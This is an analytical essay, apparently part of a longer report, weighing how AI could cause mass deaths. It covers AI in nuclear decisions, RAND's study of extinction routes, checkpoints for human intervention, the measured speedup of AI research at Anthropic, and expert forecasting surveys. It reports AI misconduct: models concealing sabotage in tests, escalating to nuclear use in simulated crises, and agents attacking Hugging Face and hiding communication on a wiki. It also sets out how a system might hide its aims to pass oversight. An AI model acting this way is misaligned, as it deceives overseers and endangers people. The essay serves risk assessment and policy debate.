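Hurricane Maria gives a better idea of how many people a long blackout can kill. In September 2017 it knocked out power to nearly all of Puerto Rico's 3.3 million people, some of whom waited almost a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died over the next five months, or about one in 1,100. At that rate, a blackout would have to affect about 1.1 billion people to kill a million.

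That comparison is rough. The storm itself killed some of the victims, which makes the blackout look deadlier than it was. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food, generators and repair crews from outside. If a whole continent lost power for months, there might be nobody nearby with enough to spare, and the death rate could be many times higher.

So a cyberattack would need to do three things that no attack has done: hit many regions at once, damage equipment that takes months to replace, and keep repair crews from getting around the problem. AI makes the first much more plausible. At $168 each, attempts on 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost less than $2 million, and no criminal gang has enough skilled hackers to try that many by hand. AI helps less with the other two, because equipment differs from plant to plant and a company can send someone to turn a valve. Unless combined with another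 disaster, a cyberattack looks like the least likely of these routes to a million deaths.

One such disaster would be a war. A government that lost its power grid or military communications might not know who had attacked it, or whether missiles were about to follow.

### AI in nuclear and military decisions

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use them. Russia didn't join either statement.

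Nobody outside these governments can check whether they keep such promises, which also cover only the last step. A president who decides whether to launch relies on radar, satellites, intelligence reports and advisers, and AI can affect all of these while a human hand stays on the button. RAND researchers described three ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarizes:

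- A government could deliberately give AI a part in its nuclear decisions.
- AI could deceive the people in charge, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data.
- AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely by hacking them.

The first two don't require an AI that is hostile or even very capable. A system that summarized intelligence reports badly could mislead a president without anyone intending it.

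Armies already use AI in conventional war, and human approval has sometimes been cursory. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is accurate, requiring a person to approve each strike may do little when the system suggests targets faster than people can examine them.

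Some researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves in simulated conflicts. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave five models control of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In nearly all of them, at least one model used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield.

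Like the blackmail experiments, these games may show only how a model continues a story. No government is known to have handed such decisions to a chatbot. The results are a good reason not to do so, but they provide little evidence about how likely a war is.

Any figure for the probability of nuclear war is a guess, so AI's effect on it is very hard to estimate. But even a small increase could outweigh everything else in this section. To use invented numbers, if AI raised the annual chance of a nuclear war from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the war would kill 100 million people, that would add 100,000 expected deaths a year, about eight times Righetti's estimate for AI-enabled bioterrorism. AI might also make war less likely, for instance by spotting false alarms that a tired officer would miss, and nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger.

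### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The same RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines whether AI could kill everyone with means that people already understand, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as skeptics. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

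**Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

**Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer and his colleagues thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them after most of the people who ran its power stations had died. The team couldn't say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but didn't rule it out.

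Industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. The team accepted the gases as an extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although they were unsure what AI would add. Someone would have to build a huge chemical industry and hide its purpose from every government.

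They also considered combinations of disasters. A disease would not need to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. A small, scattered population might also die out in a later natural disaster that a larger one would have survived.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded from these cases that an AI could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. They thought extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible, and that someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose too many benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the heat-trapping gases, watch more closely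 for pandemics and pay for research on AI safety.

The study's main limitation is that it covers only three known methods. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use something that people haven't thought of. No study could rule that out, which also makes it hard to give their prediction much weight as evidence.

The claim that an AI must aim at extinction is more doubtful. Critch and Tsimerman's imagined robot economy and MIRI's self-replicating machinery would both kill people as a side effect. Vermeer and his colleagues showed that extinction would have to be deliberate in the scenarios they examined, but they didn't examine either of these. Their requirements also apply to an AI that is still fighting a society able to resist it. An AI that had already taken control wouldn't need to hide, and it could take centuries to kill the last survivors.

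### Why millions could still die

Vermeer's study looked only at extinction. "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us," he writes. Most of the reasons for doubting extinction are reasons to think some people would survive, but a disease that left 800,000 people alive would still kill more than eight billion.

A much milder disease would be enough to kill millions. If it infected a quarter of the world and killed 1% of those infected, about 21 million people would die. In a nuclear war, the spread of people across the world would prevent extinction, but it would not protect those in the cities that the warheads hit.

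The four requirements mostly fall away at this scale too.

| What an AI would need for extinction, according to RAND | Would a million deaths require it? |
|---|---|
| The aim of killing everyone | No. A terrorist with a smaller aim or a government at war would do |
| Control over key physical systems | No, if people operate the weapons or the laboratory |
| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Not if people are already willing. A terrorist would still need secrecy |
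| The ability to keep going without people | No. The AI could stop working as soon as the attack began |

Although Vermeer says none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, smaller disasters could. A laboratory using AI to study a dangerous virus might let it escape, or a government might fire its missiles because a computer classified something harmless as an attack.

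## Would anyone notice and stop it in time?

A robot economy or a huge chemical industry would take years to build, and people would see it going up. Many skeptics accept that AI could be dangerous but expect someone to step in long before it kills everyone. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote that anyone can imagine an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer," and that the way to deal with it is simple: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt had come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.)

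Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They list five points at which people could step in:

- deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all
- keeping control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs
- deciding whether to automate the whole economy
- refusing it access to weapons of mass destruction
- shutting it down if it becomes a threat

The argument concludes that people are *able* to prevent extinction. That is a modest claim, and it doesn't tell us whether they would.

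Swoboda and colleagues think the last four checkpoints offer little protection against a superintelligence. It could hack into military networks, keep copies of itself in many places, or become so entangled with banks and power grids that switching it off would cause another disaster. They have more hope for the decision not to build one, but developers would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, and all of them would have to hold back. New abilities have often surprised developers, and the tools for looking inside a model can give explanations that are plausible but wrong. No leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in 2023.

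Their objections to the later checkpoints assume a system that is already much better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion. Weaker systems are easier to catch. For example, when agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped them within days.

Still, having several checkpoints can make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose people have a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous system at each of the five. If those chances are independent, the system has only a 3% chance of getting past them all. But a system that hid its aims at one checkpoint would probably hide them at the next. If there is a 20% chance that it hides them well enough to pass every checkpoint, and the 50% figures apply otherwise, its chance of getting past all five rises to more than 22%. Nearly all of that risk depends on whether people can detect hidden aims. The evidence from tests is mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro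 often concealed its sabotage while most other models disclosed what they had done.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, give a different reason to expect enough time in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, and then people and organizations slowly change how they work. Factory owners had electric power for nearly 40 years before it raised productivity much, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

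Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, since hospitals and power companies are cautious and answer to regulators. They argue that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They also doubt that AI will be much better at forecasting or persuasion than people who use AI tools. They advise governments to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few developers because they think that would create single points of failure.

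They have since explained that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article with Kokotajlo and some of his *AI 2027* co-authors on what the two groups agree on. Both think AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds what they call strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Both also want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion," in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The groups disagree mainly about how likely any of this is to happen soon.

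The argument is convincing for hospitals and power grids. It works less well for terrorists, who don't wait for a regulator's approval or need a product that works every time. And it hardly applies to the AI companies themselves, which can put a new model to work on its successor as soon as it finishes training. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. (More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.)

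### AI research at twice the speed

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

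Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public measurement, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

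"Twice as fast" is a rough estimate for one company. But if it is right, a law that takes two years to pass would come after as much progress as used to take four years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor a doubling in the pace of progress would require. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and writes that the opinions are her own.) A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how well the training method uses that power. If computing power is growing no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods come from researchers' labor and experiments, which need chips. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labor, so the company would need four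 to nine times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12 times.

Better AI could then speed up research further, producing still better AI. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation would fail if researchers had to wait for chips, or if good ideas became scarce faster than AI could find them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the extrapolation's most important assumption, that no bottleneck will stop the acceleration.

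They can't check much else either. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

### How late people notice

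Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup.

In August Anthropic told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version of the same document, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

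In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking it hadn't. METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and drew too much from a staff survey.

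In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for investors on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Eight days before the November 10 filing, Anthropic had added an admission that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

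That admission is a problem for anyone who relies on checkpoints. Anthropic had all the internal data and a threshold written for this purpose, and it still noticed late. The public is in a worse position because it sees only released models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at those can argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed much, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Companies can also keep incidents to themselves. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company seems to have known for months before this became public.

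People could also notice the danger and fail to stop it. Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behavior by both employees and AI systems. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Competition discourages companies from stopping, because a company that stops alone loses customers to rivals who carry on, and the world may be no safer for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's original filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes."

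### Would a disaster change minds?

Some people expect governments to impose strict limits after a first disaster that kills thousands of people but not millions. There is some precedent for this. The drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, and in 1962, less than a year after it was withdrawn in Germany, the United States passed a much tougher law on testing medicines. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed almost 3,000 people, and within two years American airliners had reinforced cockpit doors.

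Far deadlier events have led to weaker limits. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, and the United States and the Soviet Union then built tens of thousands more nuclear weapons. After Covid-19, countries didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until 2025. The United States didn't join, and the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens still had to be negotiated.

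Whether a disaster leads to preventive action seems to depend less on the death toll than on how much the remedy costs and whether rivals gain by ignoring it. Reinforced cockpit doors cost little, and an airline wouldn't attract customers by leaving them off. Slowing down AI would cost a great deal, and any country that did so would worry that others would pull ahead.

The response would also depend on the kind of disaster. If terrorists used AI to make a pathogen that killed 5,000 people, governments would probably require checks on orders of genetic material and stronger filters on models' output about biology. Those measures would make another such attack harder, but they would do little about a misaligned superintelligence, and governments might even want more capable AI to help with defense. Governments also couldn't recall open weights that people had already downloaded. They might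 not limit superintelligence itself until they had seen a failed takeover. A reckless, less capable system might make such an attempt, but a very capable one would avoid an attempt that was likely to fail, so governments can't count on getting this warning.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of how people respond to warnings. They killed nobody and became public while AI was improving quickly.

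Companies had already started to hold back some models. At first, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. A restricted release gives defenders time, but it doesn't slow development, because the company can keep using the model itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that progress should slow because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective." He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, a step Anthropic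 accepted immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

On September 29, six companies signed an accord on superintelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

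The US government has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that Amodei supports. Export controls can slow a rival and so give American companies more time to be careful, but they don't require those companies to take more care.

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and to delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in his newsletter *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, so investors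 don't seem to have expected these delays to cost much.

The statistician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the comparison to slowing only to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and even that overstates the delay, since Anthropic can continue its research with older models in the meantime.

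Amodei and his critics disagree most about how much extra time researchers need to reduce the risk. Amodei wrote in September that a year or two, used well, could greatly reduce it. Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, responds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that he thinks it would take many years, and points out that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Action by the United States and its allies might be enough if Amodei is right about the time, but almost certainly wouldn't be if Lifland is.

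The events of 2026 partly support the skeptics. People noticed the problem, and within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, a leading company had postponed a training run, even though nobody had died. That is quick by the standards of most industries. But the delays are voluntary and last for weeks, and the companies decide when to end them.

### Slow disasters and fast ones

Checkpoints protect best against slow disasters. An AI that meant to outlast humanity would first need fully automated industry, and people would have years to see it being built, even if they didn't know what the AI wanted.

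This protection could fail if AI took control quietly before anyone died, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Preventing extinction therefore depends on the early checkpoints, when people can still refuse to proceed.

An event that kills millions can be over much sooner. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. An epidemic is slower, but Covid-19 shows that noticing one may not be enough to stop it in time. Governments knew about the virus within weeks, and scientists developed vaccines faster than ever before. By the time Britain approved the first fully tested one, in December 2020, governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. The vaccines then saved millions of lives. A good response can therefore keep a disaster from killing a tenth of humanity and still come too late to prevent the first million deaths.

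For fast events, people have to intervene beforehand. A model can refuse to help, a supplier can reject an order for genetic material, or an officer can doubt an alarm. These checks have to work almost every time. If they stop 99% of serious attempts at an attack, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is about 40%.

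## What surveys and forecasting panels estimate

How often a dangerous system would get past every check is a matter of judgment, and several research groups have asked people for numerical estimates. The published answers include 62%, 10%, 5% and 0.12%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences in the questions. The outcomes they ask about range from an accident with 50 deaths to human extinction, and some set a deadline as early as 2030 while others set none.

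### From 50 deaths to 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also produced the forecasts of AI's health benefits, is the most useful source because the same experts answered questions about both a small disaster and an enormous one. They include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. They answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts.

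The panel first estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters gave the highest figure here, although they are usually the least worried group in studies of AI risk.

Assuming such an event happens at all, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Without that assumption, the median expert's estimates imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Most expected the cause to be an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

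The large disaster was a global catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. For this question, the panel gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gives this catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid.

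In the rapid scenario, AI can do physical work as well as people and no longer needs them to run its power stations and chip factories. This removes one of the critics' best arguments, so it isn't surprising that the estimates rise about fivefold.

None of these six figures is an overall forecast, which would also require the panel's estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives indirect evidence of that estimate from the previous wave, in April and May 2026. That survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the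 median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050.

Multiplying those figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario demands more than that nine years earlier, so the typical expert probably considered it unlikely. Suppose an expert gives it 10% and treats every other case as slow progress. The overall chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 is then

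0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Someone who thinks that METR's findings at Anthropic make rapid progress much likelier than 10% should move toward the higher set of figures.

The panel also estimated the chance that a catastrophe from any cause kills more than a tenth of humanity. With rapid AI progress, the median estimate was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who attributed most of it to AI argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others replied that the risks that don't involve AI are serious enough by themselves.

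Many of the experts who gave low figures expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action before the death toll approached 800 million. The panel gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as blocking an initial release, because the company had already released both.

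### "Catastrophic" in the Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10%, assuming organizations and governments carry on as they are.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers if they wish. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The five risks that the experts rated most severe on average received these shares of points for "catastrophic":

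- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design: 21.5%
- people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks: 21.0%
- concentration of power: 18.0%
- competition between developers or states: 16.6%
- false information: 12.8%

Misaligned AI wasn't among the five most severe risks on average, but its share for "catastrophic" was about 17%. The experts then repeated the exercise, assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Misalignment's share fell to 9%, and only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

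An outcome counted as "catastrophic" if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Harvey killed around 100 people in 2017 and did about $125 billion of damage. If AI had caused that damage, the outcome would have been in the same category as a pandemic that killed millions.

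Each expert gave one set of points per risk, covering every type of harm together, so no forecast of a million deaths can be derived from the study's figures. The list of risks suggests that many experts weren't thinking mainly of deaths. It includes unemployment and false information, which could much more easily cost $100 billion than kill a million people in five years.

Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds for different harms aren't equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. During pilot testing they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

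Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) and the press release from the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, both correctly listed all three conditions in the definition. But both put the million deaths first, so a hurried reader could easily miss that any one of the conditions is enough.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent. If each had exactly a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. But the risks overlap (an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under at least two headings), and one event could set off several of them.

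The panel was not a random sample of experts. Of the 826 directly invited or colleague-nominated people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part. Others came through professional networks or signed up through a public form. Each person rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each figure is based on between 34 and 163 people. Someone who volunteers to rate the dangers of AI weapons probably worries about them more than most.

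### What AI researchers say about extinction

News stories about expert opinion usually rely on a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

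A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, for example, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The real answers were similarly spread out, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. The median alone doesn't show that some people saw no danger and others thought it was very high.

The question has no deadline and counts disempowerment, which might not kill anyone. A researcher who expects machines to take charge peacefully in the year 2400 should therefore answer with a high number. Reporting the result as a 5% chance that AI kills everyone is a mistake, and adding "this century" makes the mistake worse.

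AI Impacts gave other researchers, chosen at random, different versions of the question. One version added a limit of 100 years, and its median was also 5%. Another asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. These medians can't both reflect what the group believes, because losing control is just one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

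Some critics suspected that unworried researchers had given up partway through the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if all the missing answers came from the least concerned people, the median would still be 5%. This is convincing about people who dropped out, but only about 15% of those invited took part, and the reply doesn't cover the much larger number who never started.

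Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a question nearly identical to the survey's, and their median answer was around 50%. But they had chosen to attend, and the event took place more than two years after the survey, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI researchers are too relaxed.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worries them most. Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, which the article contrasts with the warnings in the headlines. The two surveys are compatible, though, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which she sees every day.

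Many researchers also haven't come across the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power. Those who hadn't might find the idea persuasive or silly, but surveys of AI researchers mostly collect the opinions of people who haven't weighed up MIRI's case.

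### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers to argue with each other.

In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate was about six times as high for the first outcome and eight times as high for extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the tournament's figures from The Economist.

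The gap was narrower for all causes combined. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' median estimates were 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the difference comes from a general tendency to expect disaster.

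Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who were best at predicting the others gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. They may have had better judgment in general, but understanding what other people think is a different skill from understanding what AI will do.

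Despite the payments, few people changed their minds. About half of the experts dropped out, as did about a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who took part also weren't typical of their fields. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk very seriously, and 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The institute separately surveyed members of the public and found that their answers depended heavily on the format of the question. The median estimate for human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown examples of very unlikely events. The organizers suspect that the effect is weaker for people who are used to probabilities, but they hadn't tested that.

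The 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 2.1% is almost the same as the 2026 experts' 2% for slow progress, and the 2022 AI experts' 12% is close to the 2026 experts' 10% for rapid progress. The panels contain different people, so this could be a coincidence. But the superforecasters of 2022 may have pictured AI as a useful tool, while the experts pictured something that could replace them. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates for extinction when asked to suppose that AGI or something similarly transformative arrives by 2070.

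### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

The institute then tried to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and it published the results in 2024. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The worried participants were all experts, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and talked on video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

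A group worried about AI risk and a group of skeptics estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was stricter than usual, covering extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilization but not an AI takeover that left many people alive. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

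The two groups gave median estimates of 32% and 1% for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. These medians still differed by a factor of 32, down from 170 on the earlier question.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked several explanations for the gap and rejected the most obvious ones. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so the gap didn't come from misunderstanding. Both sides also expected powerful AI, with the skeptics giving a 90% chance and the worried group an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

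They disagreed about what happens after that:

- **Speed:** The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The skeptics' median date was 2450.
- **Goals:** The worried group thought AI systems would more often develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- **Difficulty:** The skeptics thought that killing every living person would remain hard even for a very advanced AI.
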